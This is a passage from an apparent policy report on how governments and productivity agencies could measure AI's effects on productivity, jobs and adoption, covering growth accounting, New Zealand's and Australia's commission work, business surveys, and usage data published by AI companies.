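Reorganising work around AI can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose the translation bureau from the earlier example takes ten of its 100 translators off their usual work for a year to retrain colleagues and redesign how jobs move through the office. The other 90 translate 3,600 pages a week instead of 4,000, and the bureau still pays for 4,000 hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The retraining and redesign are an investment, but official statistics do not count them as one. When output per hour later jumps, statisticians attribute the gain to multifactor productivity because their estimate of capital omits this work.

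Economists call this dip followed by a rise the productivity J-curve. The Productivity Commission cites a 2021 paper on the subject by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and warns that hard-to-measure investment could delay the measured gains from AI. Productivity growth might therefore look weak at first even when adoption is heavy, and an agency could conclude that AI was having little effect just as firms were preparing to reduce their staff.

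GDP can also leave out the value of free services. If a customer has a free chatbot translate a letter instead of paying a translation bureau, the fee disappears from GDP, although the customer still gets a translation. The Commission cites an estimate that counting free digital content properly would have raised annual growth in American GDP by 0.11 percentage points between 2005 and 2015, about half the yearly multifactor productivity gain it expects from AI. Statisticians also tend to miss improvements in quality, such as when a bank's customer service line starts answering at night.

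In public services, automation can be missing from productivity statistics entirely. Hospitals, schools and tax offices often charge no market price, so statisticians have traditionally valued some of their output by what it costs to produce. If a tax office uses AI to answer the same number of letters with a fifth fewer staff, this method shows output falling by about a fifth and productivity unchanged. Counting the letters answered would solve the problem here, but it is harder to find a good count for teaching or social work.

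Building a data centre for AI also adds to GDP, before any firm has used it to automate anything. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4%. Some of the growth in output per hour during an AI investment boom may therefore come from construction and equipment making.

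Once the equipment is running, how firms pay for it affects where the gain appears. If a bank buys its own servers, the country's capital stock grows, and part of the gain counts as capital deepening. If a bank rents the same computing power from abroad, the country's capital stock does not grow, and any gain beyond the rental fee counts as multifactor productivity. An economist comparing the two accounts might wrongly conclude that the banks had done different things.

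A rising capital share can also lower measured multifactor productivity growth. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that labour's share of output in American business fell to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. As the capital share rises, the formula gives more weight to growth in capital per hour. If capital per hour grows by 3%, raising the capital share from 0.40 to 0.47 moves 0.21 percentage points of growth from multifactor productivity to capital deepening. That is nearly the whole yearly gain in the Australian forecast, and it could happen without any firm becoming better or worse at its work.

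### Revisions and disagreements over hours

Statisticians publish early estimates from incomplete data and correct them later. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put American productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8%. The bureau, which compiles the official American figures, later cut this to 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Growth for the whole of 2025 changed much less, from 2.2% to 2.1%, which is a good reason to ignore single quarters.

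Britain's measured productivity growth depends heavily on how its statistics office counts hours worked. The office has begun to combine several sources instead of relying on a household survey. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8% above its 2019 level by the new method, but only 3.4% above by the old one. Over some seven years, the gap is about three-quarters of a percentage point of growth a year, more than three times the Australian estimate of AI's effect on multifactor productivity. An agency that switched between the two series could easily mistake the change in method for a productivity gain from AI.

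Ireland's GDP is hardly usable for detecting automation by AI. It fell by 7.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and then grew by 10.2% and 5.5% in the next two, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026). The 5.5% figure was an experimental early estimate, which Eurostat has since raised to 5.9%. A few multinational companies can move the national total by booking profits or production in Ireland. The country's productivity council would need a measure that excludes these companies.

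Multifactor figures also arrive later than labour productivity figures, because statisticians must first estimate capital. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* reported the American results for 2025. On the same timetable, a government would learn in late 2027 how AI had affected multifactor productivity in each industry during 2026.

### What the 2026 figures show

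American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Forecasters had expected 2.8% overall. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over a full year at 2.1%. That is about the same as in 2025 and slower than in 2024, so the annual figures show no recent acceleration in American productivity growth.

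In the euro area, GDP rose by 1.3% over the year to the third quarter and hours worked rose by 0.5%, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026), so output per hour grew by about 0.8%. In Britain, output per hour rose by 2.5%, with output up by 2.0% and hours down by 0.5%. When Australia's Treasurer ordered the Commission's inquiry, the terms of reference described the country's productivity growth in the decade to 2020 as the slowest in 60 years.

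Several people have linked these figures to AI, but mostly without saying how much AI contributed. Europe Data's *AI adoption helping to 'reshape the euro area economy', says ECB's Lane* (2026) reported that Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, said AI adoption was "reshaping the euro area economy". McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles note a suggestion in the *Financial Times* that greater use of AI may partly explain Britain's strong third quarter. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* connected a jump in US productivity growth to 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 with heavy investment in AI. Growth over the full year was only 1.9%.

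Strong productivity can have other causes. Firms that are reluctant to hire can raise output per hour for a while by asking more of their existing staff. However, Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) reported that a lack of hiring might be holding American productivity back. Weak hiring could also be a result of AI, and we cannot tell from the productivity figures which came first.

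Surveys of workers offer a more direct estimate. The Productivity Commission cites a 2024 American survey suggesting that AI was already saving 1.4% of all working hours. If workers had used all that time to produce more, output per hour would have risen by about 1.4% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, or 0.7 percentage points a year. That would be a substantial part of American productivity growth in the period. But some workers may have used the time for longer breaks or tasks that added little, so 0.7 points is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate.

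### What a government could use

An agency could use growth accounting to check extreme predictions. If AI were already adding 2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, total growth of 2.1% would mean that everything else was contributing almost nothing, which is possible but hard to believe. The same figures are compatible with a smaller effect of about half a point, or with no effect.

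The method is much weaker for tracking jobs, since productivity can rise most where firms cut staff, as it did in the translation example. An agency could reduce the risk of misreading a gain, at little cost, by always publishing output and hours separately. Britain's 2.5% gain came as hours fell, which calls for different questions from a gain made while hours rise, although an ageing population or lower immigration can also reduce hours.

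The forecasts may be more useful to a monitor than the productivity figures if the agency keeps checking the forecasts' inputs. The adoption rate matters most in the Australian calculation, and an agency can compare it with what firms are doing long before any effect reaches GDP. If firms used AI for 30% of the suitable tasks instead of 70%, the Commission's 2.3% estimate would shrink to about 1%.

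## What have productivity agencies said about AI so far?

New Zealand's Productivity Commission found little sign in 2020 that technology was about to disrupt work, but advised the government to keep watching. Australia's commission has estimated what AI could add to productivity and left the effect on jobs to another agency. Neither commission produced a measure of AI and kept it updated.

### New Zealand's inquiry

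In 2019 five New Zealand ministers asked their Productivity Commission how technological change would affect work and how the government should prepare. They expected a sense of how large the effects might be in different scenarios, not detailed numerical predictions. The Commission's final report, *Technological change and the future of work* (March 2020), made 35 findings and 18 recommendations. An earlier draft, *New Zealand, technology and productivity* (2019), explains the Commission's reasoning about AI at length.

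According to the draft, AI would severely disrupt the labour market only if it kept improving quickly, it replaced workers more often than it helped them, and the rest of the economy created too little new work to make up for the losses. The Commission found no agreement among researchers on any of these points.

The Commission therefore looked for disruption in existing statistics. It reasoned that if technology were spreading unusually fast, productivity would grow quickly, workers would change jobs more often and people would start more businesses. In many rich countries the opposite was happening. The share of American workers who had held their main job for five years or more rose from 44% to 51% between 1998 and 2014. New Zealand's rate of business start-ups fell by around 30% between the early 2000s and the years 2009 to 2013.

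The Commission also relied on occupational churn, which measures how much the mix of occupations changes. Suppose a country has 1,000 clerks and 1,000 carers, and ten years later it has 800 clerks and 1,200 carers. Churn is the 200 jobs lost plus the 200 gained, divided by the original 2,000 jobs, or 20%. Atkinson and Wu found from American records that churn in recent decades was the lowest since 1850. Churn also had no clear relationship with unemployment over that period, so the Commission saw no reason to expect technological change to bring mass unemployment.

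The New Zealand Productivity Commission decided against making its own forecast of job losses. Existing forecasts differed widely. Frey and Osborne had put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, and an adaptation of their method gave 46% for New Zealand. Arntz and colleagues, who looked at the tasks within each job, classed only 9% of jobs in 21 OECD countries as automatable. McKinsey expected New Zealand to have a net loss of 600,000 jobs by 2030 if firms adopted automation early, and a net gain of a million if they adopted it late.

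The Commission objected that these models mostly measured what was technically possible, and that some counted the jobs technology destroys but not the ones it creates. Many also used American job descriptions, although a New Zealand office manager may do quite different work from an American one. Because the models covered only known technologies, an unexpected one could make the real effect much larger or smaller.

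The 2019 draft concluded that automation was unlikely to displace workers widely in New Zealand over the following 10 to 15 years. The Commission thought stagnation was a greater danger, with weak productivity growth and a significant risk of high unemployment. It wanted firms to adopt technology faster.

### How the reasoning has held up

The evidence so far supports the Commission's doubts about job-loss forecasts. The predicted losses had not appeared in labour market data by 2020, and in the Australian figures described earlier, employment was still growing in 2026 even in the occupations most exposed to AI.

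Research for New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) also supported the Commission's view of the recent past. *Labour market impacts of technology change* (Allan and Sanderson, 2021) used an annual business survey to compare firms that reported a major change of technology with firms that reported none. Only 6% to 9% of firms reported a major change from 2005 to 2016. Those firms added staff much faster than the others in the two years after the change, but they hired only slightly more graduates, about half a worker extra in a firm of 140.

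Allan and Sanderson's findings are good evidence that new technology was not causing mass layoffs in New Zealand before 2017, but much weaker evidence about AI. The survey did not show what the new equipment could do, so they could not tell whether firms had bought ordinary computers or machines that replace workers. They also noted that some firms reporting no change might have cut costs by outsourcing work, which could affect staff in much the same way as automation.

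The Commission's argument from statistics that show a slowdown has a more serious weakness, because many things besides technology affect those statistics. Much of the rise in American job tenure came from an ageing workforce and a fall in the number of new businesses. If ageing lowered the rate of job changes by three percentage points while technology raised it by two, the rate would fall by one point, and an analyst might conclude that technology was having no effect.

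The draft itself included several scenarios in which this reasoning would fail. One was the productivity J-curve described earlier, in which a government would see weak productivity growth shortly before a rapid change. The Commission was right that the statistics showed no disruption in 2019, but those statistics could not rule out disruption in the following decade.

The draft's description of AI is now its most outdated part. It cited the researcher Gary Marcus's suggestion that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, might be "approaching a wall". The Commission did not endorse this view, and it also listed recent successes, including a system that read lips more accurately than people. But the draft gave ministers the impression that rapid progress and an approaching plateau were about equally plausible. Less than three years after the final report, OpenAI released ChatGPT,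 which had more than 100 million users within two months, according to Australia's Productivity Commission.

That does not yet disprove the claim that technologies spread no faster than they used to. The New Zealand draft cited a McKinsey review in which 25 technologies, introduced over about 60 years, took 5 to 16 years to reach half of their potential users. It also warned against comparing consumer products with technologies that firms use in production, because firms have to reorganise their work first. For example, an insurer may need years to change how it handles claims, while millions of people can start using a chatbot in a weekend.

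### The indicators New Zealand proposed

The Commission recommended that the government monitor technology adoption and labour market change in New Zealand and abroad. It expected any break from past trends to appear first in countries that adopt technology faster. Monitoring other countries is sensible for New Zealand, which is small and imports most of its technology, because a change in American hiring might give it some warning.

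The 2019 draft proposed eight indicators:

| Indicator | Change that might point to technology | Latest New Zealand data in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Job creation and destruction | A lasting gap between the two | 2016 |
| Types of employment | A large shift to self-employment or temporary work | 2018 |
| Business starts and exits | Both rise | 2015 |
| Wage growth by skill level | Pay stalls for some groups | 2019 |
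| Involuntary job loss | More workers lose their jobs | 2017 |
| Leading local firms compared with global leaders | The productivity gap closes | 2012 |
| Best local firms compared with the worst | The productivity gap closes | 2012 |
| Occupational churn | Churn rises | None |

Nobody had calculated occupational churn for New Zealand, so the Commission relied on evidence from the United States and Australia. Calculating it would probably have required detailed census data that were not publicly available. The two indicators of how technology spreads between firms were seven years out of date when the draft appeared.

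None of the eight indicators measures AI directly. They could show that the labour market was changing, but a government would need separate data on which firms used AI to find out whether AI was responsible. The measure of involuntary job loss covers only people who were out of work when surveyed, so it misses anyone who had already found another job. And if accounting firms hired fewer graduates because AI was doing the routine work, the job creation rate would fall slightly, but the table would not show that the missing jobs were for graduates.

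The Commission knew that official statistics had gaps, and pointed out that New Zealand had no reliable count of gig workers, who find jobs through apps or work as contractors. It also gave the government a usable starting list, for which most of the data already existed.

In its *Government response to the New Zealand Productivity Commission’s report on technological change*, received in June 2021, the New Zealand government accepted the idea and promised that Stats NZ (the national statistics office) and MBIE would regularly publish selected indicators. They would start from the Commission's list and look for gaps that new survey questions could fill. The results might appear in a continuously updated dashboard, a joint annual report or both.

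However, Stats NZ could not significantly change its main household labour survey at the time because it was moving its surveys to a new system. The promised series does not seem to have appeared. MBIE already had a general *Labour market dashboard*, but its page, dated July 2022, carries a notice that the dashboard is no longer being updated.

MBIE commissioned two surveys. Kantar Public's *2023 NZ Future of Work Survey* (2023) asked the country's largest employers what technology they expected to adopt in the next five years and how it would affect jobs and skills. Verian's *Future of jobs report part 2* (2024) covered workers. The surveys could help a government understand how each group sees the future, but they do not form a time series because they covered different people. Expectations are also a poor substitute for records of what firms have done, since an employer may plan to automate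 its call centre and then change its mind.

Other agencies could face similar problems to New Zealand's Productivity Commission. It could recommend monitoring but had no mandate to carry out policies or programmes, and the government gave the task to two organisations with other priorities. The government later closed the Commission, which can therefore no longer check what happened to the indicators.

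### Australia's estimates and other people's data

Australia's Productivity Commission began its recent work on AI with three research papers in early 2024. The first, part of *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), covered AI uptake and productivity. It reviewed existing research and did not collect new data.

The most useful observation for a monitor is that firms often adopt AI "by default", when a supplier adds it to software they already use. A small shop might get an AI tool in an update to its accounting program and never think of itself as an AI user. Many small productivity gains of this kind could add up to a large one that would be hard to attribute to AI.

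Estimates of AI adoption in Australia already varied widely. The national statistics bureau found that 1% of businesses used AI, IBM found 24%, and CSIRO, the national science agency, found more than 44%. A small survey by Datacom, an IT company, found 72%. The Productivity Commission suggested that the surveys differed in sample size and in what businesses understood by AI. Its five priorities for government included building public trust and improving access to data, but not measuring adoption better.

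The paper barely covered workers losing jobs. It presented AI partly as a remedy for labour shortages and forecast that most firms would use it in the short term to help workers make decisions. The Productivity Commission took a similar approach in *Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its submission to a Senate inquiry. The three main points listed for the submission concern AI's productive potential, regulation and access to data.

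Jobs got more attention in the Commission's 2025 inquiry into data and digital technology. HCAMag's *Productivity Commission warns of 'painful' transition in AI adoption* quoted a warning in the August interim report that AI would "inevitably" bring "painful transitions for workers whose roles are made redundant". The Commission said the government might need to help retrain people if many lost their jobs. But it pointed to Jobs and Skills Australia, the government body that advises on future workforce needs, for an assessment of who would be affected. That agency's study was due later that month.

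The study was out by December, and the Productivity Commission summarised it in a box in its final report. Jobs and Skills Australia had found that in most occupations AI was more likely to assist with the work than to automate it. But its modelling predicted that, compared with an economy without AI, AI would cause job losses at first and support additional job creation later. The Commission called the overall effect on jobs "highly uncertain".

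This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's estimate that a 4.3% productivity gain would be worth A$116 billion a year, which assumes unchanged employment and hours. At that rate, each 1% of output is worth about A$27 billion. If AI also cut total hours worked by 1%, and output fell in proportion, nearly a quarter of the gain would disappear. The Commission's report includes both the productivity estimate and a summary of the employment modelling but does not combine them.

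The final report also took its evidence on adoption from others. A box on whether Australia was falling behind drew on seven outside sources, including a Deloitte survey, PwC's analysis of job advertisements and a World Bank comparison of ChatGPT's web traffic. These sources measure different things. Web traffic, for example, includes teenagers' use of ChatGPT for homework, and job advertisements miss firms that train their existing staff.

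Some of the report's adoption figures are difficult to reconcile. In the introduction, the Commission wrote that an estimated 68% of Australian businesses had adopted AI by March 2023. In the box, it cited a government tracker showing that 33% of firms with up to four employees had adopted it by early 2025, compared with 82% of firms with 200 to 500 employees. Since the smallest firms make up most Australian businesses, the two sources must have counted adoption differently, and a minister who compared 68% with 33% might wrongly conclude that firms were giving up AI.

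The inquiry gathered some first-hand evidence from businesses and other groups that wrote in about what they were doing. Mining companies described AI systems that run trucks, trains and drills, and banks and retailers described customer chatbots. The Commission received more than 700 submissions on its interim report alone. Through submissions, a standing inquiry body can learn about new uses of AI before statisticians have written a survey question about them. But firms choose what to report, and they have more reason to describe a helpful chatbot than a cancelled graduate scheme.

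The analysis of jobs seems to be missing more because of the inquiry's terms of reference than because of a lack of data. The Treasurer had asked for priority reforms that would raise productivity, and the Commission responded to that request. The Commission did have data, and it acknowledged that the inquiry's results relied partly on de-identified tax, welfare and business records held by the statistics bureau.

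The Commission recommended one monitoring programme, for AI's effects on copyright, and nothing similar for employment. It wanted the government to spend three years following the market for licensing material on the open web, creators' income from royalties, and the limits that foreign courts place on AI companies. If the problems had not been resolved by then, the government could set up an independent review. A programme for workers could follow the same plan, perhaps tracking entry-level hiring, hours and pay in occupations exposed to AI, with a date for deciding whether to act.

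### The Commission's public statements in 2026

The Commission's leaders have since concentrated on adoption and regulation. In *Foundations for a flourishing Australia*, Danielle Wood (2026), who chairs the Commission, argued that AI's expected contribution of about 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth would be a substantial improvement, because Australia's growth had averaged only 0.3% over the past decade. She said Australian firms were a little behind those in Britain, the United States and Germany in adopting AI, and urged them to use it for more than writing up meetings. She spoke at length about lifelong learning but did not mention workers losing their jobs to AI.

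Stephen King, one of the two commissioners who led the 2025 inquiry, welcomed the prime minister's plans for AI a month later. *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* (King, 2026) discusses regulation, data centres, copyright and secure access to foreign models. It does not discuss job losses either.

MacroBusiness' *Productivity Commission wrong on AI jobs impact* quotes Wood as saying that Jobs and Skills Australia had found AI could fully or mostly automate about 4% of jobs and assist with some tasks in more than 30%. She said governments would have to start thinking about ideas such as a universal basic income if AI turned out to replace workers more than it helped them.

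The 4% figure dates from August 2025 and has the same limits as the exposure scores described earlier. Wood's remark about a universal basic income raises the question of how the Commission would find out that AI was mainly replacing workers. The Commission has not said what evidence would change its view.

The government divides the subject between the two agencies in the same way. In a response to a parliamentary committee, published by the employment department (DEWR), it cited the Productivity Commission on AI's effect on output and Jobs and Skills Australia on its effect on work. The division is reasonable, since Jobs and Skills Australia has the expertise on occupations and its study covers displacement and entry-level roles. When the government wanted regular monitoring of AI and jobs, DEWR built the framework, basing it on the Jobs and Skills Australia study, the official labour force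 survey and an index of online job vacancies.

### One-off reports and repeated indicators

Some of Europe's National Productivity Boards covered AI's impact on productivity in their 2025 reports. That alone does not show whether a board measured anything new, reviewed other people's research or made a forecast.

A board could publish the same AI figure in its annual report every year, such as the share of firms using AI for a core task, with separate figures for large and small firms. If it covered AI one year and housing the next, ministers could not see a trend.

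Neither New Zealand's nor Australia's productivity commission has published such a trend. New Zealand's commission proposed indicators and left the government to maintain them. Australia's cited different adoption surveys in 2024 and 2025, so comparing its two reports gives little indication of how far AI had spread. The closest either country has come to a repeated indicator is a framework for monitoring jobs from Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which is a ministry rather than a productivity agency.

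## Can surveys and usage data show how far AI has spread?

Surveys can show roughly how many firms use AI, and AI companies' own records can show what people use it for. Neither source shows the share of suitable tasks for which firms use AI, the number on which Australia's productivity forecast most depends. An agency could still publish regular estimates of how far AI has spread, but the results would depend heavily on whom it asked and how.

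### Four official surveys

Government statisticians in the EU, Britain, the United States and Australia already ask firms about AI.

| Survey | What the statisticians ask | Firms covered | Frequency | Delay | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU enterprise survey, coordinated by Eurostat | Do you use any of eight listed AI technologies, for any purpose? | Firms with 10 or more staff | Yearly | Results in December of the survey year | 20% (2025) |
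| UK Business Insights and Conditions Survey | Do you use any of a list of AI technologies? | All sizes, but not finance, farming or most public services | Every two weeks | Days | 35% of firms with 10 or more staff (June 2026) |
| US Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Do you use AI in any business function? | All employers except farms | Every two weeks | Weeks | 17% to 20% (December 2025 to May 2026) |
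| Australian Business Characteristics Survey | Did you use AI during the year? | Most employers, but not government or education | Every two years | A year after the period covered | 12% (2024–25) |

AI adoption in the EU barely changed between 2021 (7.7%) and 2023 (8.1%). It then rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports adoption of 42% in Denmark and 16.4% in Italy. National offices use harmonised questions, so Italy's productivity body could compare the two countries directly.

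Britain publishes its figures much faster. ONS, the national statistics office, finished one survey round on 28 June 2026 and released the data on 2 July. AI adoption among firms with ten or more staff had risen from about 12% in late 2023 to 35%. It was 28% among smaller firms and 49% among those with at least 250 staff.

Only 26.7% of firms replied to the British survey, compared with 87.9% in Australia. In the United States, the Census Bureau gets about 20,000 replies from each batch of 200,000 firms. Low response rates distort the results if firms that use AI are more willing to answer than firms that do not. The British survey also leaves out finance, one of the industries that use AI most. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) put adoption at about 30% in American finance at the end of 2025, against 18% of all firms.

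Australia's survey has a good response rate but is slow. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* reports that 35% of large businesses and about 11% of small ones used AI in the year to June 2025. The share of large businesses was 9% in 2021–22. The bureau collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026 and published them in June.

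The survey's next round covers 2026–27, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business methodology* (2026). If the bureau keeps to the same timetable, the results will appear in mid-2028. Until then, the Productivity Commission's newest figure from this survey will cover the year to June 2025. The bureau also dropped the round planned for 2023–24, so the series has a gap just when generative AI, which produces text and images, was first spreading.

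### How wording and firm size change the answer

Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November the bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%.

*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, compares this survey with Eurostat's. Among EU firms that use AI, only 21% use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production.

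The difference in survey wording could easily mislead a minister. The EU's AI adoption rate, 13.5% in 2024, looked almost twice the American rate of about 7% in early 2025. But if only AI used in production is counted, American firms were ahead, at 7% to about 4%.

The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European ratio to the American figure and estimated that about 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose. The new, broader question yielded only half that share. The economists suspect much of the remaining gap arises because Eurostat lists specific technologies, while the Census Bureau asks about AI in general. A manager who says the firm does not use "AI" might still report using speech recognition.

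Statisticians can also count either firms or their workers. The table below uses Allen's figures for the share of American firms and jobs in each size group. The adoption rates are round numbers chosen to be close to the Census results.

| Staff | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Assumed adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% |
| 50–249 | 4.1% | 17.3% | 30% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

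With these numbers, about 18% of firms use AI, but about 30% of employees work for a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found a similar gap in its own survey data, where 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of business executives put the employment-weighted share of firms using AI at 78% in November 2025. Weighting by employment cannot fully explain why the figure is so high. The survey's list of technologies included robotics and autonomous vehicles, and Allen suggests that senior managers may feel pressure to report that they use AI.

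Survey results also conflict in Australia. The official survey found that about 11% of small businesses used AI, but the Australian Government's *Australian AI Adoption Tracker report shows business harnessing AI* puts the share at 41% for small and medium-sized businesses. IT Brief Australia's *NAB says 42% of Aussie SMEs use AI to boost productivity* (2026) reports a similar result from a bank's survey.

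Timing may explain some of the difference, since the official survey asked about the year to June 2025. But adoption in the EU rose by only 6.5 percentage points in its fastest year, so growth alone probably does not explain a 30-point gap. An agency should therefore use one series to track the trend and publish any others separately.

### What a yes-or-no adoption rate misses

An insurer that runs every claim through AI counts the same in an adoption rate as a firm where one designer uses it for pictures. ONS recently began asking firms how extensively they use AI. Only 10% of adopters with ten or more staff said they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all firms that size. Adopters used an average of 1.6 AI technologies, up only slightly from 1.4 in 2023. ONS treats the answers on extent as provisional, partly because large firms were often unsure.

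Surveys of workers show the same difference between trying AI and relying on it. Allen reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% used it daily.

A simple adoption rate also does not show which tasks AI affects. In the Census Bureau's more detailed survey, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The most common tasks were writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment, but firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to report this.

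This correlation may arise because struggling firms both cut staff and look for new technology. It still gives an agency a reason to track how many functions firms use AI for. The adoption rate would not change if every firm that now uses AI in marketing extended it to accounts and customer service.

Staff also use AI without their employer's approval or knowledge. In Britain, 55% of working people said they used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms reported using it. Part of that gap arises because the first figure includes education and because large firms employ more people. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while the business itself had adopted it in 18%. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the disagreement between American surveys, because executives now report high adoption themselves.

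Surveys can also miss AI that comes built into the ordinary software firms use. About one in ten respondents to the American survey answered "do not know" in late 2025, and others may have said no by mistake. An agency could reduce this problem by asking firms which accounting, payroll and customer-service programs they use, then asking the suppliers which of those contain AI.

### Usage data from AI companies

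AI companies can see what people ask their systems to do, including work their employers don't know about. Several now publish statistics from these records.

The Anthropic Economic Index covers the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Anthropic samples conversations and has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each one to measure how complex the task is, what skill it takes, whether it is for work, study or personal use, how much autonomy the user gives Claude, and whether Claude succeeds.

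The classification system also matches work tasks to the occupations that usually perform them. A request to reconcile invoices would probably count towards bookkeeping, even if the user was not a bookkeeper. Anthropic (2026) separates automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, from augmentation, where the user works through it with Claude. A labour ministry would want to know if the automated share of bookkeeping tasks was growing, although some of those tasks may not have been done before.

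OpenAI publishes similar data on ChatGPT under the name Signals. The October update, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages up to September 2026, so the data were less than a month old when they came out. Software sorts work-related messages using O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation. The dataset leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so it probably understates business and technical use. OpenAI publishes separate figures on organisations.

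Classifying messages by task can give a misleading picture of who is using AI. OpenAI classified work messages from American users whose occupations it knew. It found that 61.5% involved generic tasks, such as writing emails. Another 21.8% involved tasks typical of the user's own occupation, and 16.7% involved tasks typical of a different occupation.

If a marketing manager asks ChatGPT to write a small program instead of asking a programmer, demand for programmers could fall. A survey of programming firms' AI use would not detect this. A task-based index would count the request under programming, so an agency might wrongly conclude that programmers were automating their own work.

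Microsoft has a broader measure, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts with anonymised data from its own platforms, then adjusts for internet access, population and the market shares of other devices and operating systems. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts this share at 17.8% worldwide and 31.3% in the United States.

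This measure could help a small country compare itself with others, since *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 147 economies. But it does not show whether people used AI at work. Microsoft's adjustments also leave a lot of room for error. A survey that Allen cites found that about half of Americans used generative AI outside work in November 2025, well above Microsoft's estimate for early 2026. Coverage is weakest in Russia, Iran and parts of China (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026).

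A single company's records reflect its own customers. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 of them to their usage, roughly 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of American employment, and only 12% were women. If more nurses began using Claude, health tasks would take up a larger share of Anthropic's index even if those nurses had only switched from ChatGPT.

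Usage records also end when the AI system gives its answer. As TechInformed points out, OpenAI's analysis does not show whether anybody used the output or whether it was any good. An agency that combined several companies' figures would get a broader view, but it would count some people twice and miss firms that run AI models on their own computers.

The companies can change their methods too. Anthropic did so in June 2026, partly because users were giving Claude longer tasks to do on its own and chat transcripts no longer captured enough of the work. The change was sensible, but an agency following the series would need to mark the break in the data.

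### Linking adoption to company accounts

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) tested how adopting AI affects firms. Their working paper, *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, was published by the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, and combines the bank's yearly survey with financial accounts for more than 12,000 firms outside finance. Adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with the gains concentrated in medium-sized and large firms. Adopters also paid higher wages and did not cut employment in the short run.

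Well-managed firms may be both more productive and quicker to buy AI, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would not have isolated AI's effect on productivity. The researchers therefore matched each EU firm with American firms of the same size and sector that had similar investment, innovation, management practices and outside finance. They then used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI to predict the EU firm's adoption.

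Economists call a predictor used this way an instrument. For example, a talented manager at a Polish parts maker may both raise its productivity and buy AI early. That manager has no influence over how many similar parts makers in Ohio use AI, so if adoption in Ohio predicts productivity in Poland, the manager's talent cannot be the reason.

The method fails if something else affects both groups. For example, a worldwide surge in demand for electric car parts could lead American firms to buy AI while also raising output per worker in Poland. The researchers controlled for sector, country and year, which reduces this risk but may not remove it. They also had only about 800 American firms to match with the EU firms, so a few unusual American firms could affect the estimates for many EU firms.

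The study is also limited by its definition of adoption, because the survey question combined "big data analytics and AI". Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, three of the paper's co-authors, report that 46% of EU firms used these technologies in 2025, more than twice Eurostat's figure for AI. A retailer that has analysed its sales data for years might count as an adopter. The 4% gain is therefore not an estimate of the effect of chatbots or newer AI systems.

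The employment result is reassuring about layoffs at firms that adopted AI, but it covers only those firms' total staff. If the translation bureau from the earlier example kept all its translators and used AI to win clients from a rival, the rival might cut jobs. An adopter could also replace graduate posts with senior ones without changing its headcount.

### What an agency could get, and at what cost

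Any productivity agency can already use the published survey tables, and OpenAI lets anyone download and reuse its Signals data for free (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Download data and methodology*). One economist could probably maintain a quarterly bulletin showing official adoption rates alongside AI companies' usage figures. Ireland's council, for example, could start with the Irish statistics office's estimate that 20.2% of enterprises used AI in 2025 (CSO, *Artificial Intelligence*).

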